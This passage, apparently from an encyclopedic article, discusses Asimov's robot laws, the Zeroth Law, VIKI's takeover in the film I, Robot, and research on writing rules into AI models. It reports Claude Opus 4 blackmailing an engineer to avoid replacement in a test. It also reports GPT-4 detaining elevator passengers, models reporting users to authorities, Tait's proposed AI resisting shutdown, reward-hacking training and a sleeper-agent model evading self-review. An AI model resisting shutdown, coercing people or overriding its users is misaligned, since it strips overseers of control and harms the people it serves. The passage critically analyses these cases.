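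Daneel proposes a law numbered zero because it overrides the First wherever the two conflict. It forbids a robot to injure humanity as a whole, or to stand by while humanity is harmed. Fandomania's *The Fourth Robot Novel*, a fan review, notes that Daneel traces the idea to the dying words of Elijah Baley, the human detective who had been its partner. Baley had compared humanity to a tapestry in which one life is a single thread. Daneel's law is worded almost the same as Calvin's, but she was guessing at a change that had already taken place in the Machines. Daneel reaches the law by argument, and nobody builds it into either robot.

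In Asimov's *The Caves of Steel*, Baley reflects that a robot could harm a person only if it were clever enough to see a long-term benefit to humanity. Jacques Brécard's 1956 French translation had already turned this idea into something close to a formal exception to the First Law.

Giskard is the first robot to act on the Zeroth Law. It confronts Amadiro and Mandamus at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania and damages Amadiro's mind to stop him. Mandamus then explains that Amadiro wanted to poison the Earth within years, while he himself would have spread the poisoning over many decades. Giskard lets Mandamus start the slower version, which will give people time to leave, and erases his memory of it. Reger summarises the reasoning: people will have to colonise the galaxy and will form a single empire, which will end the conflict between Earth and the Spacers. Giskard cannot be certain of this,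 and the strain of breaking the First Law destroys its brain. Before it fails, it passes its mental powers to Daneel.

Herbie, the earlier mind-reader, broke down because it could see two hurts and avoid neither. Giskard can see only the injury to Amadiro, which is certain and immediate, while the benefit is a prediction about the distant future. Multiplying lives by probability would have made the choice easy, since even one chance in a hundred of saving a billion people amounts to ten million lives on average, but it would also justify almost anything done to one person. Giskard's doubt is fatal because the First Law still strongly compels it to protect individuals, which limits what a robot can do in humanity's name.

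The meaning of "human" can also shift. In "That Thou Art Mindful of Him" (1974), two robots decide that they are more rational than people and so have a better claim to be called human and to be obeyed. Reger finds the ending unusually sinister for Asimov. Clarke points out that a designer could also narrow the definition, for example by teaching a robot to recognise only people with a certain accent as human. In *Robots and Empire*, Daneel and Giskard reject such definitions and count every member of the species as human.

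In *Foundation and Earth* (1986), set thousands of years later, the explorer Golan Trevize finds Daneel on the Moon and asks how a robot can tell what injures humanity as a whole. Daneel admits that "in practice, we could never decide". A robot can estimate the injury to a person, but "humanity is an abstraction". Daneel kept the law and tried to change humanity. It helped to create Gaia, a planet whose inhabitants share one mind, as a first step towards a single mind spanning the galaxy. Such a mind would make humanity part of a single organism, and a robot could judge an injury to that organism much as it judges an injury to a person. Gaia's own rule extends the First Law further, to all life.

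These novels also suggest that robots harm people by looking after them too well. The Spacers have more robots and live longer than anyone else, yet they decline. When Trevize visits Aurora, once a leading Spacer world, he finds it deserted and overrun by wild dogs. Giskard expects leaving Earth to make people vigorous again, and the settlers go on to fill the galaxy, in an empire with hardly any robots. If comfort weakens people, the Zeroth Law can require robots to withdraw their help, although the inaction clause seemed to demand the opposite. Yet Daneel has been secretly guiding history since Baley's time, so people still depend on a robot they don't know about, even after giving up household robots.

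### VIKI's revolution

Alex Proyas's 2004 film *I, Robot* began as an original script called "Hardwired", which Jeff Vintar wrote in 1995. It was a murder mystery in the style of Agatha Christie, set entirely at the scene of the crime. A human investigator questions several machines about a scientist's death, including a robot named Sonny and VIKI, a supercomputer with a permanent smiley face. Disney acquired the project first, and 20th Century Fox took it over several years later. When Fox decided to use Asimov's title, Vintar added the Three Laws and renamed his heroine Susan Calvin. Akiva Goldsman then revised the script for Will Smith. The film is credited only as "suggested" by Asimov's book.

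Smith plays Del Spooner, a Chicago detective in 2035 who distrusts robots. After a car crash, a robot rescued him and left a twelve-year-old girl to drown because he had the better chance of surviving. VIKI, the central computer of the company that makes the robots, does its calculations for the whole species. It concludes that people will cause their own extinction unless stopped, and that the laws therefore require it to take charge. It directs the newest robots through a network link to impose a curfew and fight anyone who resists. Spooner and Calvin eventually destroy VIKI with the help of Sonny, a robot whose maker gave it the ability to choose whether to follow the laws.

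| | The Machines | VIKI |
|---|---|---|
| Means | Slightly biased economic advice | Robots that use force and kill people |
| Secrecy | They never explain, and Calvin can only guess | It hides its role at first, then defends it openly |
| Outcome | They remain in control of a peaceful world | Spooner's group destroys it, and the new robots go into storage |

VIKI and the Machines start from the same idea, that protecting humanity can justify harming some people. In the book, the original First Law still limits the Machines to doing minimal harm to an individual. It restrains Giskard so strongly that breaking it kills him. VIKI has no such restraint and shows none of Giskard's doubt. It is also much worse at protecting itself, because its uprising gives people an obvious enemy to destroy, while the Machines' opponents cannot be sure that anyone is acting against them.

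The film took about $353 million worldwide, so many people probably first met the laws there. It restored the robot uprising that Asimov had wanted to avoid, and made the laws themselves the cause. In a recording, the dead scientist Lanning tells Spooner that the Three Laws lead to "only one logical outcome", revolution. In the book, they also lead to a robot running in circles, a well-meant lie and a spaceship stocked with beans. Ticket sales don't show how audiences understood the laws, but the film presented them more simply than the book did, as a safety system that ends up endangering the people it is meant to protect.

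## Why AI safety writers cite the laws against written rules, and how well the argument holds

After the film came out in 2004, the Singularity Institute, an early AI safety organisation, ran an event and a website called "3 Laws Unsafe" to counter the expectations the laws had given people about robots. People still propose using the laws. In September 2026, when warnings from AI company staff about human extinction were in the news, the technology investor Tyler Winklevoss wrote that Asimov had settled the question of AI safety in the 1940s. He thought the leading AI companies could "hardcode Asimov's Laws of Robotics into their models" straight away, and asked why they had not.

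Novak (2026), in *Noted Brain Genius Tyler Winklevoss Thinks Isaac Asimov Already Solved the AI*, answered that "harm" has countless definitions, that simple rules are hard to follow even in "Runaround", and that AI models are black boxes that nobody knows how to alter reliably. Some of these objections hold up better than others.

### What counts as harm

Novak imagines an AI agent that steals billions of dollars from a bank. If "injure" means physical injury, the agent has injured nobody immediately, although customers who lose their savings may soon be unable to buy food. Under a broad definition, high interest rates also injure borrowers, so an AI might have to refuse a lot of ordinary business. Izak Tait (2025), in *Vindicating the Three Laws of Robotics*, takes the broad definition to its limit: annoyance is a form of distress, and almost anything a robot does might annoy somebody,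 so the robot might never act.

The inaction clause makes a broad definition of harm even less workable. Somebody is always at risk of some harm, so the robot always has a First Law duty to act. Because the First Law outranks the Second, the robot might never obey anyone.

A researcher at the University of Memphis emailed several roboticists to ask whether engineers could build the laws into real robots. Their replies appear on an undated page from the university, *The 3 Laws of Robotics*. James Kuffner of Carnegie Mellon University asked how he was supposed to encode "come to harm" in a digital computer. Aaron Sloman of the University of Birmingham pointed out that whether an act counts as harm can depend on who does it. A parent who forcibly holds a child back from danger is being a good parent, but people might regard the same act by a stranger as harm.

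Kuffner's question matters less now, because a language model learns the word "harm" from text and needs no definition in code. It may still apply the word in ways the rule's author didn't intend. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) describes giving the Three Laws to GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, and telling it that it was a robot operating an elevator. In the scenario, an earlier passenger had mentioned a deadly virus and a government order to stay put. A couple who seemed unaware of this got in and insisted on going to the lobby. GPT-4 shut the doors and locked the couple in for their own safety. When told that some time had passed, it let them out, reasoning that keeping them longer risked doing more harm than good.

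He and colleagues offer this conversation as an illustration, and a single conversation cannot show how often models behave this way. But GPT-4's decision follows quite naturally from the laws as written. The couple's request was an order under the Second Law, the virus was a danger under the First Law's inaction clause, and the First Law overrides the Second. GPT-4's only evidence of the lockdown was a passenger's statement, and the laws do not specify how sure a robot must be before it detains people.

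In their main study, He and colleagues measured how much models disagree about what a rule requires. They used 56 rules adapted from Anthropic's 2023 constitution rather than Asimov's laws. The constitution is a written set of principles for training and guiding the company's Claude models. Five openly available models judged whether the responses in 1,000 real chatbot conversations complied with each rule. For 20 of the rules, at least one model disagreed with the others in more than half of the conversations. For a rule that the response must "indicate a desire solely for humanity's benefit", this happened in 86 per cent of conversations.

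Some of this disagreement probably arose because the judges had to apply the rules even where they weren't clearly relevant. For example, it is hard to tell whether advice about a spreadsheet indicates a desire solely for humanity's benefit.

He and colleagues then tested the five most disputed rules on 5,000 conversations, using entropy as the measure of disagreement:

*H* = −Σ *p* log₂ *p*

Here *p* is the share of judges who gave each verdict. The entropy is 0 if all five judges agree, 0.72 if they split four to one, and 0.97 if they split three to two. The most disputed rule, about recognising a right to equality, averaged 0.81. The researchers also gave the judges instructions for interpreting the rules, twelve in all, based mostly on the principles that courts use to read statutes. The best instruction reduced that average to 0.55. For a rule about preferring human control, the average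 was 0.64 with no instruction and between 0.43 and 0.67 with one, so some instructions did not help.

Rewriting the rules worked better. In a separate experiment, one model rewrote five rules and another judged them, reading each rule in twelve different ways. A rule that responses must "discourage and oppose" torture and cruelty had an entropy of 0.265. The rewritten rule, that responses "must not promote or condone" them, had an entropy of 0.027. Most of the seven people who reviewed the new wording saw no substantial change in meaning, but the new rule no longer requires the model to oppose cruelty, only to avoid supporting it. U.S. Robots made much the same change to Nestor 10's First Law.

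They did object to some other rewrites. One turned a rule about reducing long-term risks to humanity into a requirement that every response include a safety-promoting song or rhyme. Judges can easily agree on whether a response contains a song, but getting songs was not the rule's purpose. He and colleagues acknowledge that a rule everyone reads the same way may still not match what its author intended.

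Rules can be useful even when their words are vague. Human laws are full of vague words, and He and colleagues describe how legal systems deal with them. Courts follow earlier decisions, consult records of what the lawmakers meant, and can set aside a provision that is too vague or leads to an absurd result. Higher courts can correct lower ones. AI training has few equivalents. The vagueness of "harm" is therefore a good argument against giving a machine three sentences and leaving it to work out the rest, but a weaker one against written rules that come with a way to settle what they mean.

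### Cases nobody foresaw

Clarke concluded that Asimov's stories refute the idea they started from, that a set of rules can reliably constrain robots. Clearer wording would not answer his objection, because several of his examples do not depend on vague words. In one story, someone tells a robot to add a chemical to a glass of milk and tells a second robot to serve it. The person who drinks it dies, although neither robot knew it was hurting anyone. Clarke also imagines an attacker who disables a robot guard by ordering it to wait, and a man who threatens to kill himself unless a robot hurts somebody else.

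Clarke tried to write down the extra laws that the robots in the stories seem to follow. On his list, a robot may not act unless the laws govern its actions, may not help to build a robot that is free of them, and must do the job it was programmed for. Robots that work under other robots also need a law about obeying them, which raises the question of who supervises the robots in charge. Clarke thought this longer list would still not always produce the right behaviour, and that its complexity would make the old problems worse and add new ones.

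His claim that the stories disprove the idea is too strong, since Asimov chose the accidents for their plots. The researcher at the University of Memphis took nearly the opposite lesson from the same fiction, that the laws seem almost perfect because robots fail only in such improbable circumstances. The stories show that a robot could obey its rules and still do something terrible, but not how often this would happen.

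Even a low failure rate may be too high, though. A system that handles ten million requests a day and fails once in a million will fail ten times a day. If a system controls weapons, even one failure could be unacceptable.

Tait blames all the trouble on Asimov's loose wording and offers a version of the laws in mathematical form. Its central quantity is the damage, physical or psychological, that an action is expected to do to each person:

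*d* = E[ ∫₀ᵀ e^(−λ*t*) *r*(*t*) d*t* ]

*r*(*t*) is the rate at which the action damages the person at time *t*, *T* is how far ahead the AI must look, and λ is how quickly later damage loses weight. E is the average over the possible outcomes. Unless people have consented, the AI must choose an action that keeps *d* below a threshold *X* for each of them. If no action does this, it must choose the one that does the least damage to the person it harms most, and it considers total damage only to break a tie.

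This deals with annoyance, which would usually fall below the threshold. It would also have let Herbie pick the less hurtful answer instead of breaking down. But much of the vagueness remains in the numbers, because Tait leaves *X* and *T* to the legal authorities, and somebody still has to decide how much damage a lie or an hour locked in an elevator does.

The formulas also have unforeseen cases. Suppose the threshold is 10 and the AI has only two options. One does 11 units of damage to one person, and the other does 10.9 units to each of a thousand people. The formula selects the second because its worst-affected victim suffers slightly less, although the total damage is 10,900 instead of 11. Tait's First Law also permits a robot to follow an order that does 9.9 units of damage to each of a million people. Both results occur because the formulas don't add up damage across people. Tait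 had a good reason for this, since a robot that did add it up might kill one patient and use the organs to save several others.

The worded and mathematical versions of Tait's laws also differ slightly, although the text was meant to close every loophole. When two people of equal authority give conflicting orders, the written Second Law favours the more efficient task, while the formula favours the earlier order.

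A more serious problem is that Tait's AI may resist being shut down when it calculates that this would increase harm. Tait defends this by arguing that the aim is a safe machine, not an obedient one. However, the AI relies on its own estimate of harm. If that estimate is wrong, it will resist the people trying to correct it, much as VIKI does in the film. Tait's definitions partly answer the complaint about vague words, but they do not answer Clarke's objection.

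Formal rules work best where designers can list the possible actions and their effects. Tait cites a 1994 paper by Daniel Weld and Oren Etzioni, who made "do not harm" a constraint that a planning program could not break, whatever its goal. Such a program can rule out a harmful plan if it has a correct description of what each step will do, which a robot among people rarely has.

### Putting a law into a trained model

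When Winklevoss wrote "hardcode", he assumed that engineers could write a law directly into a model. Asimov's engineers design the laws into the positronic brain, but nobody writes a language model's behaviour line by line. Training produces that behaviour by adjusting billions of numbers.

Doug Blank of Bryn Mawr College foresaw this difficulty in his email to the Memphis researcher. He expected a capable robot's behaviour to emerge from many lower-level systems whose internal language its makers would not know. They could no more wire a law into it, he argued, than surgeons could operate on someone's brain to stop them breaking the law. That argument still holds, but his other objection, that most robots could not even recognise a human being, is dated, since GPT-4 readily understood that its passengers were people who might catch a virus.

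Clarke had seen a related problem in the 1990s. If a machine's values are scattered throughout the system, nobody can replace them when society's values change.

Companies therefore train models towards the behaviour they want. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare a model's answers, and further training makes the kinds they prefer more likely. The writer and computer scientist Cal Newport thinks the result is not so different from Asimov's built-in laws and fails in similarly unusual situations. One of his examples is a test that Anthropic reported in 2025. Its researchers made Claude Opus 4 an assistant at a fictional company and gave it invented emails showing that an engineer planned to replace it and was having an affair. Asked to consider the long-term consequences for its goals, the model tried to blackmail the engineer. Like one of Asimov's plots, the test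 shows what the model could do under pressure, but not how often it would do so in ordinary use.

Anthropic's Constitutional AI method uses written principles more directly. In the original version, as He and colleagues describe it, a model answers potentially harmful requests, and a copy of it criticises each answer using a randomly chosen principle. The model then revises the answer, and the company trains it on the revisions. In a second stage, a model compares pairs of answers against a random principle, and training favours the one it judges better. The principles affect the finished model only through these judgements about what they mean.

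Unlike Asimov's laws, these principles had no ranking, so a principle about being as helpful as possible could conflict with one about safety, with nothing to settle which should win. One principle called for the answer that was "less risky for humanity in the long run", which is close to the Zeroth Law. He and his colleagues suggest that a model might read it as a reason to act against an individual user. They mention that Claude Opus 4 sometimes tried to report users to the authorities for what it saw as seriously immoral conduct, which Anthropic had not explicitly trained it to do, but they admit that it is hard to show that the principle caused this.

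Kolář (2026), in *Emergent Alignment*, used Asimov's laws in training. Earlier research had found that training a model to cheat on coding tasks can make it behave badly in unrelated conversations. Kolář trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on such tasks, but added a step in which the model reviewed its own answers using a question based on the Three Laws. When the model judged an answer unethical, the method paired it with an ethical alternative, and training pushed the model towards the alternative. A larger model then scored the trained model's replies to 24 harmless questions. The replies averaged 91 over five runs, compared with 85 for models trained without any safeguard and 87 for models trained with Constitutional AI.

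The laws themselves seem to have contributed little to the improvement. Kolář repeated the experiment with the Zeroth Law added, with "what would Jesus do?", and with a question about what a reasonable, law-abiding person would do, and the choice of question made almost no difference. Any of the questions was probably enough to make the model use ideas about right and wrong that it already had. The improvement is also less impressive than it looks, because the judge often gave scores of 85 or 90 to answers that it merely disagreed with.

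The method can also miss hidden problems. When Kolář tried it on a "sleeper agent", a model that other researchers had trained to misbehave only after a particular trigger, the model's self-review found nothing wrong until the trigger appeared.

Current practice combines these approaches. According to Nautilus' *Isaac Asimov Showed Us How to Avoid the AI Apocalypse* (2026), companies tune most commercial chatbots with human or AI feedback, and some also use a loose list of principles and a few hard rules for high-risk areas. Wendell Wallach and Colin Allen recommended a similar combination in their 2009 book *Moral Machines*, arguing that fixed rules and learning from experience both have serious flaws. For robots, Pierre Sermanet and colleagues at Google DeepMind generated scenarios of good and bad behaviour and distilled a constitution from them, as He and colleagues describe. Asimov, by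 contrast, started with the laws and then looked for cases that broke them.

The computer scientist Stuart Russell would give up fixed rules. In *Human Compatible* (2019), as Nautilus summarises it, he proposes that a machine's only aim should be to satisfy human preferences. The machine should be uncertain what those preferences are and learn about them by watching what people do. An elevator robot built this way would have had a reason to tell the couple about the virus and see whether they still wanted to go to the lobby. Russell acknowledges difficulties with the idea. An obvious one is that people often do things they later regret, so their behaviour is an unreliable guide to what they want.

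### Whether the laws are fair, and who should answer for harm

Sloman had a moral objection as well as a technical one. He told the Memphis researcher that the laws were a form of "speciesism". He argued that a robot as intelligent as a person, with as many friends and dependants, should live under the same ethical rules as everyone else, and that building Asimov's laws into it could be wrong. The philosopher Susan Leigh Anderson also rejects the laws as a basis for machine ethics. Tait cites her view that they should be replaced by a richer system in which a stronger duty can override a weaker one.

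Sloman's objection applies only to robots that have moral standing, and Tait replies that researchers have not agreed that any current AI system is conscious. If such a robot existed, better engineering would make its situation worse by binding it more tightly to the orders of strangers.

Robin Murphy and David Woods raised a more practical objection in a 2009 paper, arguing that responsibility for ethical machines belongs to the people who design and deploy them. Asimov's laws place the duties on the robot, which cannot pay compensation or lose its licence. Clarke notes that the manufacturer still owns the robots in most of Asimov's stories, so liability is fairly clear. He found liability much less certain in real legal systems and wanted lawmakers to settle it in advance.

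Holding people responsible does not make built-in limits unnecessary. A company that expects to pay for accidents has good reason to install such limits, and compensation does little good after a disaster. But people also decide whether a machine has any limits. Winklevoss wrote that nobody needs the government to explain how to make AI safe. A working First Law would prevent a machine from serving as a weapon, and Novak points out that the Pentagon has already rejected much narrower restrictions. When Anthropic refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance or autonomous weapons, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth blacklisted the company.
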